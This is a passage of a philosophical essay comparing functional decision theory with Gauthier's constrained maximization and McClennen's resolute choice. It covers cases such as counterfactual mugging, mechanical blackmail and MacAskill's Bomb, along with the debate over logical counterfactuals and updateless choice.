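A constrained maximizer cooperates with her twin if she expects her twin to cooperate. But two constrained maximizers who both expect defection will both defect, which confirms their expectations, so Gauthier's definition does not settle what they should expect. Neither can get better treatment by acquiring the disposition, since the other cannot detect it. McClennen's players cooperate if they know each other to be rational. He therefore agrees with FDT about ordinary rational twins, although he relies on their shared rationality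 and the FDT agent relies on the similarity of their reasoning.

FDT and constrained maximization, as Gauthier defined it, give different verdicts if we replace the twin with someone who will cooperate whatever anyone else does. This player's choice does not depend on the FDT agent's decision function, so the FDT agent defects and gets $1,001,000. A constrained maximizer expects cooperation and considers the result of mutual cooperation fair, so she cooperates and gets $1,000,000.

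It is less damaging to a claim about their underlying standards. If other cooperators would still cooperate with someone disposed to exploit only unconditional cooperators, that disposition would serve an agent better than Gauthier's, and his own way of assessing dispositions would favour it. McClennen's argument gives no reason to spare the unconditional cooperator either, since the agent can gain her cooperation without a cooperative plan.

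Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an agent who values getting fit at $1,000,000 and each skipped gym visit at $1,000. Getting fit takes a few dozen visits. They say a CDT agent never goes, because no single visit is necessary or sufficient for getting fit. The FDT agent sees that next week's decision will be like this week's, so she goes, even though she has made no plan.

The contrast with CDT is overstated. If the number of days left equals the number of visits the agent needs, every visit is necessary, and a CDT agent who expects her later selves to notice this will go. The published equation also has a problem here. Next week the agent will observe a different date and a different number of past visits, so setting today's output need not change next week's. An agent who chooses a policy avoids this problem. A resolute agent would also go if she had planned to, but without a plan she has to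 rely on McClennen's suggestion about what she would have resolved.

In **counterfactual mugging**, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, she gives the agent $10,000, but only if she predicts that the agent would have paid her $100 on tails. The coin lands tails, and she asks for the $100. Paying now brings no benefit, so CDT and EDT agents refuse. An FDT agent evaluates its response to the request across both coin outcomes. Assuming a perfect predictor, paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950 and refusing has an expected value of zero, so the FDT agent pays.

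Gauthier's 1986 view can support paying in the counterfactual mugging if the agent acquired the disposition to pay before the toss, when its expected value was $4,950. His 1994 test cannot, at least for a single act, because after tails she is $100 worse off than if she had never committed herself. McClennen's appeal to the interests of both her earlier and later selves fails for the same reason, unless she would otherwise have paid a fee to bind herself, in which case even the self who sees tails saves the fee. The hitchhiker, by contrast, has already benefited by the time she has to pay. The mugging therefore distinguishes FDT from Gauthier's revised view and from McClennen's in a way the hitchhiker problem does not.

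Now suppose the predictor uses a mathematical fact instead of a coin, such as whether a distant digit of pi is even. Before doing the calculation, the agent gives each answer a probability of one half. Afterwards she knows the winning answer was never possible. She pays if her starting beliefs *P* still give that answer one half, and refuses if they already include the result. The equation does not specify which mathematical facts belong in *P*. A resolute agent at least has a definite starting point, which is what she knew when she made her plan.

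### What it means to suppose a different output

These verdicts assume that the agent can work out what would change if her function had a different output. But a function's output on a given input is a mathematical fact, so she has to suppose something impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a satisfactory account of such reasoning "the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT". Their equation requires a diagram that already shows what depends on the output, and they do not know how to construct one from observation.

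Schwarz doubts that the gap is easy to fill. When mathematicians suppose a false claim, they usually do so to derive a contradiction, from which anything follows. If FDT in fact favours one-boxing, supposing that it favours two-boxing would imply both that box B is empty and that it contains a million. Schwarz also asks what the agent should hold fixed. If changing FDT's output in one problem changes it in others, she might choose an act in one problem because of the advantages of a different act in another.

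Yudkowsky and Soares reply that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false. They add that an FDT agent needs to answer only narrow questions, such as how a predictor would have responded. This offers some reassurance, but mathematicians don't yet know whether an open conjecture is true, while an FDT agent may have to suppose that her function outputs an act when she has already worked out that it does not.

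Schwarz suggests that the agent could instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A." There are possible agents of that kind, so the supposition is not impossible. It would also bring FDT close to Gauthier's view, because the agent would be comparing kinds of agent.

Yudkowsky and Soares consider a variant, FDT′, in which the agent asks what would happen if she used a different decision function. They argue that this does not help, because the predictor has predicted her actual function. For the prediction to match her act, she must imagine the predictor treating that function as if it behaved like another one, which again means supposing something impossible. This reply is weak against Schwarz's suggestion when the predictor has examined the agent herself, because a predictor who examined a different kind of agent would have made a different prediction. The reply is stronger in the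 case of the twin, because the twin might have been the same even if the agent had been a different kind of person, and the supposition would then give her no reason to cooperate.

### Predictors who do not run the function

The philosopher William MacAskill raises a different problem in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). Most predictors do not need to model anyone's reasoning. A predictor might know only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two, or that the transparent box is green, the agent's favourite colour. An FDT agent would naturally treat such a link as a correlation and take both boxes. Yet the appeal of taking one box never seemed to depend on how the predictor made her prediction. MacAskill adds that if a simple physical process were gradually made more like a predictor, FDT's verdict would suddenly change at some arbitrary point.

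This objection is weaker against Parfit's hitchhiker than against Newcomb's problem. The driver only has to detect whether the agent is sincere, but to be sincere, the agent herself has to work out in the desert what she will decide in the city. Gauthier's account covers some cases that FDT may not. A neighbour can recognise someone's cooperative disposition from her face or past conduct without modelling her reasoning, and that is enough for the disposition to bring rewards.

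MacAskill also denies that there is a fact about which algorithm a physical system runs. He compares a familiar calculator with a foreign one that shows the same digits but displays a minus sign exactly when the familiar one doesn't. The two compute different functions if the sign has its usual meaning, but the same function if it means "positive" in the foreign country. Nothing in the machines determines whether they compute the same function, so MacAskill concludes that there is no fact about whether a predictor runs the agent's algorithm, or about what FDT implies.

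One can answer that an FDT agent could rely on the two displays varying together, however one reads the sign. But she still needs to know which regularities count as dependence and which are coincidences, and FDT has no account of this. A disposition or a plan may be hard to detect, but Gauthier and McClennen don't need a theory of computation to say that an agent has one.

### Doing without logical counterfactuals

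Abram Demski, who has written on FDT and updateless choice, replied in a comment on MacAskill's critique that FDT was an umbrella term, vague partly by design. He thinks updateless choice is a clearer example of the approach. In a one-player game, one can draw a tree of everything that might happen and compare policies by their expected value at the start, without using logical counterfactuals. In the mugging with a random coin, "pay on tails" is worth $4,950 and "refuse on tails" is worth nothing, and an agent could follow either policy.

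The reply makes the theory precise for many of the cases that motivated it. But whoever draws the tree still has to decide whether the prediction varies with the policy. MacAskill's question arises again when the predictor knows only that the agent is Scottish.

Cooper and colleagues explore another way to avoid logical counterfactuals, keeping CDT but changing the agent's beliefs about where she is. If the predictor simulates her, she may be the simulation, in which case taking one box causes the predictor to fill the real agent's box. Suppose she gives this a probability of one half and cares about the real agent's winnings. One-boxing then has an expected advantage of 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500. Cooper and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, CDT with such beliefs permits the policy that was best in advance. FDT is therefore not the only systematic way to justify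 one-boxing, its best-known verdict.

Demski's reply also narrows the gap with McClennen. In a game with one player, an updateless agent does what a resolute agent would do if she had adopted the best plan before the first move. The updateless agent need not have adopted the plan, and she keeps to the policy even when her later self only loses by it, as in the mugging. These differences concern when a plan binds an agent and do not require a new account of what depends on her choice. Demski acknowledges that the reply does not cover games with several players or uncertainty about mathematics. In those cases FDT relies on something that McClennen's theory lacks, and FDT still needs an account of logical counterfactuals to handle them.

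## Problems of the older theories that functional decision theory may inherit

A complete account of logical counterfactuals would specify what depends on an FDT agent's choice, but it would not explain why she should keep to a rule when doing so now does her more harm than good. Gauthier faced the same question. Critics also asked whether his theory works only for people who can detect one another's dispositions, and what makes two conditional cooperators cooperate.

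### Acting on a rule that no longer pays

In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit grants that it can be in someone's interest to have a disposition, and rational to acquire it, but he denies that this makes it rational to act on the disposition. In his example, two people live on a desert island and neither can deceive the other. One keeps threatening to set off a bomb, hoping to make her companion her slave. The companion can stay free only by becoming someone who ignores threats, so she does. Then, in a momentary lapse, the threatener says she will blow them both up unless she gets a coconut. On Gauthier's early view, it is rational for the companion to ignore this threat and die, and Gauthier once accepted that.

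Gauthier later required that the agent still have reason to believe that acquiring the disposition made her life go better. Parfit changes the story to satisfy this requirement. Ignoring threats saved her life some time ago, and a rescue party has just landed on the beach. If she hands over the coconut, she will soon be free, but under the revised view she should still refuse and die, because the past benefit outweighs the cost. Gauthier could count a disposition only while it benefits the agent, but then he could no longer show that she should keep a promise she could secretly break.

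In a second example, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him too irrational to respond to threats, and the robber, who sees him take it, gives up. While drugged, the man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Burning them achieves nothing, but it results from an advantageous disposition, so it is rational on Gauthier's view.

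FDT does not have this implication. An FDT agent judges each output by what depends on it, and whether the robber leaves depends on whether the man would open the safe, not on what the man does to his manuscripts. The coconut case is harder. If the threats she receives usually depend on predictions of how she will respond, an FDT agent has to count the threats that her refusal prevents as well as the one she faces.

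FDT also avoids an inconsistency that Mark Vorobej found in Gauthier's defence of nuclear retaliation. *Retaliation Rationalized* (MacIntosh 1991) sets out the argument. The best disposition before an attack is to retaliate, because it deters, but once an attack has happened deterrence has failed and the best disposition is not to retaliate. An agent who judges acts by the best disposition should therefore not retaliate, and if she foresees this she cannot rationally intend to retaliate. An FDT agent gets the same answer however often she reconsiders, because she always counts the situations in which nobody attacked. Parfit could still ask why those situations should matter to someone who knows she is not in one of them.

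### Blackmail and the bomb

Yudkowsky and Soares accept this consequence in a case they call mechanical blackmail. A blackmailer has information that would incriminate both herself and the agent. She has written a program that will publish it, which would cost each of them $1,000,000. Once the program is running, only a $1,000 payment from the agent can stop it. She runs it only if she predicts that the agent will pay. Once blackmailed, CDT and EDT agents pay, because losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000, but an FDT agent refuses.

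If the blackmailer never errs, someone who would refuse to pay never gets the letter. Suppose instead that the blackmailer mistakes a refuser for a payer 0.09% of the time. A payer loses $1,000 for certain, while a refuser loses 0.09% of $1,000,000, or $900, on average. The FDT agent therefore refuses even after getting the letter and knowing that the blackmailer has made a mistake. The average losses are equal at an error rate of 0.1%, and above that the agent pays. Yudkowsky and Soares give 0.011% as a rate at which the agent would pay, but refusing would then cost only $110 on average, so they probably meant 0.11%.

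Schwarz calls it "insane" to advise an agent not to pay a blackmailer even when $1 would save her from ruin, because she no longer has the option of not being blackmailed. He concedes that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

In the Bomb case from MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, an agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb that will burn her to death if she takes it, and Right is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor simulated her and put the bomb in Left if and only if the simulation took Right. The predictor, who errs once in a trillion trillion cases, left a note saying that she had predicted Right. The agent is the last person in the universe, so nobody will predict her choices again. According to MacAskill, FDT implies that she should take Left.

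Let *D* be the dollar loss that would be as bad for her as this death. Someone who would take Right always pays $100, while someone who would take Left loses *D* only if the predictor errs, so her expected loss is *D*/10²⁴. Taking Left is the better policy unless *D* is more than $10²⁶. An agent could avoid this conclusion by putting no finite price on her life, but she would then have to pay any price to avoid even the smallest risk of death.

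The outcome also depends on what the simulation saw. One commenter on the critique pointed out that the simulation may have seen Left without a bomb. The best policy is then to take Left when it is empty and Right when it holds a bomb, so an FDT agent survives. The conflict arises only if the simulation also saw a bomb, in which case the agent cannot tell whether she is the simulation. If she cares only about herself, this uncertainty favours Right, because a simulation loses nothing by taking it. The commenter added that updateless choice cannot represent selfish values, because it ranks whole histories of the world without marking which person in them is the agent.

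MacAskill's objection relies on Guaranteed Payoffs, the principle that an agent who knows exactly what each act would bring her should choose the best one. This is plausible, but it also implies that the hitchhiker should not pay the driver once she is in the city. Guaranteed Payoffs is what separability requires of an agent with no uncertainty left, and McClennen had already rejected separability. Anyone who thinks the hitchhiker should pay therefore needs a different objection to taking Left.

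### Replies from utility and from the prior

Yudkowsky and Soares defend these choices by the results they produce. They say that their argument from precommitment gets its force from the more basic argument that FDT agents get more of what they want. They write that anyone would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter followed FDT, so it would be strange if parents had to hide the correct theory from their children. MacAskill answers that this depends on the circumstances, since a parent who already knew what a long-dead predictor had put in the boxes would hope that the daughter followed CDT.

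Parfit raised a more general objection to Gauthier, that a belief about rationality can be useful but false. A demon might reward people for believing that an act is rational only if the agent is called Bertie and wears a pink bow tie. The belief would then be useful, but that would not make it true. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that this demon is unfair, since they claim only that FDT does best in "fair" problems, where outcomes depend on what the agent does in the problem at hand and not on how she reaches her decision. They admit that they cannot yet define fairness formally. Even with a definition, they would have to explain why success in fair problems makes an act rational, and not just useful to be disposed to perform. They could also give Gauthier's answer that acts have no standard of their own comparable to truth.

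Demski's defence, in comments on the critique, is that anyone who states a decision problem should have in mind a definite procedure that puts agents into it, and should judge the agents by how they do across everything the procedure might produce. Bomb specifies a predictor and an error rate, so it describes a range of outcomes, and an agent who would take Left meets the bomb in only one case in 10²⁴. By Demski's standard, Left is best. Demski compares complaining on seeing the bomb to complaining about a bet at excellent odds because one happened to lose it.

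MacAskill objects that judging by earlier probabilities gives absurd results. Someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus, but has since tasted both and prefers hummus, would still have to order avocado. Demski replies that the best policy is to order whichever sandwich the person turns out to prefer, so the tasting still guides the choice. In Bomb, by contrast, what the agent would do on seeing the bomb affects whether she sees it.

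That answers the sandwich example, but the comparison with betting is weaker, because a gambler who has lost has nothing left to decide, whereas the agent can still take Right. She is more like a gambler who has lost and could leave without paying, and the dispute is over whether she should pay.

### An escape that FDT lacks

Gauthier's 1994 test requires that a commitment leave the agent better off than if she had never made it. The hitchhiker's commitment passes this test, but the commitments in the other two cases fail. Without a commitment about the boxes, the agent would have taken Right and lost $100 instead of burning to death. If she had not committed to refusing blackmail, she would have lost $1,000 instead of $1,000,000.

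| Case | CDT | Gauthier's 1994 test | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitchhiker, in the city | Keep the money | Pay | Pay |
| Mechanical blackmail, error rate 0.09% | Pay | Pay | Refuse |
| Bomb, with *D* below $10²⁶ | Right | Right | Left |

Many people would find the middle column the most natural. It violates Guaranteed Payoffs, but only when the agent has already received something worth more than she now gives up. McClennen can say much the same, at least if the agent could not have bound herself, because the self who sees the bomb gains nothing from a plan to take Left.

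Gauthier's test avoids this problem, but an agent known to follow it invites the blackmail that an FDT agent usually avoids, and in cases like Bomb she almost always pays $100 that an FDT agent would have saved. Yudkowsky and Soares could not adopt the test without giving up their theory, because an agent who follows it judges a commitment by how it has turned out, whereas an FDT agent goes on counting outcomes that her observations have ruled out. On this point FDT is more open to objection than Gauthier's final view, and closer to the position he abandoned.

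### Judging the agent and the act separately

MacAskill would keep what is attractive in FDT by judging acts, characters and rules separately, each by its own effects. Under this "global" CDT, defecting in a prisoner's dilemma can be the right act even though the right sort of person to be is one who cooperates, for instance because others can tell who would cooperate. Likewise, paying the driver is an irrational act that comes from a rational disposition. Parfit similarly points out that, on the ordinary self-interest theory, people should already acquire useful dispositions. He denies only that acting on them must be rational.

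The view is consistent, but its advice to the hitchhiker is awkward. Once she is at the cash machine, on this view she should keep her money, and if she is likely to follow that advice, the driver can foresee that she won't pay. Demski thinks the levels should agree, so that the best procedure follows the best policies, which select the best acts. Demski also notes that if we can judge anything by its effects, we can judge an algorithm's output for a given input that way, and "Left" is then the best output in Bomb. MacAskill could accept this and still call the act irrational.

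Some people sympathetic to FDT would present its advice as a theory of commitment, and leave the question of which acts are rational to decision theory. Everyone agrees that an agent can benefit from binding herself before a blackmailer or a driver predicts what she will do. She might therefore commit now, permanently, to doing whatever it would have been good to commit to, even in situations she has not foreseen. She would then pay the driver, and even take Left, out of loyalty to her earlier self, while granting that these acts are irrational.

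FDT goes further than global CDT, which recommends a disposition only because of the effects of having it. A general commitment made today can influence a driver the agent meets tomorrow, but not a predictor who died long ago. In Bomb, it therefore helps only if the prediction already depended on the agent's decision function, as FDT assumes. Accepting global CDT also means conceding Parfit's main point, that an agent can be right to bind herself to an irrational act. Yudkowsky and Soares do not concede this, since they offer FDT as a theory of rational choice.

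MacIntosh proposes revising the agent's preferences. If coming to prefer retaliation would better serve her present preferences, it is rational for her to acquire that preference, and retaliating will then maximize her utility. Schwarz similarly suggests that someone proud enough to prefer mutual ruin to paying a blackmailer is a poor target, and can refuse while following CDT. This may be good advice for raising children or designing agents, but it does not settle the cases as stated, because their payoffs already include everything the agent cares about.

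### Whether others must be able to read the agent

Gauthier's argument requires people to be fairly good at telling the two kinds of maximizer apart. In his example with a population split evenly between them, the argument works only if two constrained maximizers are more than three times as likely to recognise each other and cooperate as a constrained maximizer is to be exploited by a straightforward one. The hitchhiker, by contrast, should be a payer even if the driver predicts correctly just over 50.03% of the time.

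Most of this difference comes from the stakes. When the population is evenly divided, Gauthier's condition simplifies to *p*/*q* > 1/(*u*″ − *u*′), where *u*″ is the value of mutual cooperation and *u*′ that of mutual defection. If these values are 0.999 and 0.001 instead of his 2/3 and 1/3, the ratio need only exceed about 1.002, because mutual cooperation is then worth far more than mutual defection and exploiting a cooperator adds almost nothing. The hitchhiker's payoffs are like these. She also runs no risk of misjudging the driver, who has already helped her by the time she pays.

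Greene (2013), in *Rationality and Success*, argues that others only need to be able to predict what an agent will do. They don't need to see her beliefs, as Parfit supposes in his hitchhiker case, or her dispositions, as Gauthier supposes. A driver who learns that the hitchhiker now means to pay will still leave her behind if he expects her to change her mind. Greene thinks such predictions are common, for example in decisions about tenure, marriage, parole and security clearances. They need not be very accurate. In Newcomb's problem, any accuracy above 0.5005 is enough, or above roughly two-thirds if each extra dollar matters less to the agent the more she has.

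As with MacAskill's Scots, an FDT agent has no reason to pay a driver whose prediction does not depend on her decision function, even if that prediction is accurate. FDT therefore requires less accuracy from the predictor than Gauthier's theory seems to, but is stricter about how the prediction is made.

Parfit also objects that the most profitable disposition would be to seem trustworthy while remaining self-interested. Gauthier at first replied that people are too translucent to manage this. He later gave up the claim that they cannot deceive others, and Parfit thinks Gauthier's argument needs that claim. The objection is serious for Gauthier, who wanted to show that it is rational to be moral, because a gifted liar would have no reason to keep her word. It is less serious for FDT, because Yudkowsky and Soares never tried to show that an agent would keep its word when the driver cannot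 read it at all. In that case, an FDT agent promises to pay and then keeps the money.

### What makes either of them cooperate

Two constrained maximizers who know each other's dispositions perfectly may still not know whether to expect cooperation or defection, since either expectation would confirm itself. To predict what the other will do, each must first work out what the other predicts about her, which depends on what she predicts about the other.

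This gap does not show in Gauthier's calculation, because *p* is the chance that two constrained maximizers both recognise each other and cooperate. If they recognised each other every time but always expected defection, *p* would be zero. In the original example, the constrained maximizer's expected payoff would then fall from 0.408 to 0.308, below the straightforward maximizer's 0.383. She could break the tie by aiming for the better of the two outcomes, but Gauthier's definition of the disposition does not include that principle.

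FDT avoids this circle for exact twins because the agent treats the two choices as one output, so she does not have to predict her twin's choice first. Yudkowsky and Soares apply the same reasoning to a vote. Voting costs an agent $1,000, and she receives $1,000,000 if and only if she and nine others all vote. They say that CDT agents who know the others are also CDT agents will stay home unless they are already convinced that the others will vote. FDT agents, they say, will vote because each expects the rest to reason as she does.

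The contrast is too sharp, since a CDT agent should vote if she thinks there is more than a 1 in 1,000 chance that all nine others will. But CDT does not determine what she should expect the others to do. If ten CDT agents are all sure that nobody will vote, they all stay at home, and their belief turns out to be correct.

Most agents are similar but not identical. Suppose that with probability *s* the other player's choice would change along with the agent's, and that otherwise it is independent of hers. In the twins' game, she gains $999,000 by cooperating if the choices are linked and loses $1,000 if they are not, so an FDT agent cooperates whenever *s* is above 0.001. In a game that pays 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 4 to the defector and 0 to the cooperator when only one defects, she gains 2 by cooperating if the choices are linked and loses 1 if they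 are not, so *s* must be above one-third for her to cooperate.

FDT does not say how to find *s*. Demski gives an idea of what finding it would involve. Suppose a tenth of Scots read a certain fairy tale as children, and the tale helps explain why a Scottish agent takes both boxes. When she supposes she takes one box, she should perhaps suppose that this tenth would too, but not the other Scots. To apply this to a stranger, she would need to know which of her reasons the stranger shares and how much each contributes to the decision.

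Gauthier's circle can also arise when both players follow FDT but use different procedures. An FDT agent facing a constrained maximizer who predicts her accurately can treat that player as a predictor, and she cooperates because this secures cooperation in return. But if two FDT agents each base their choice on a prediction of the other's, the output of each agent's procedure depends on the output of the other's. The diagrams that Yudkowsky and Soares take from Pearl normally contain no such loops, so someone has to decide which output comes first. An agent whose output comes first can secure cooperation by cooperating, while one who takes the other's output as given will defect.
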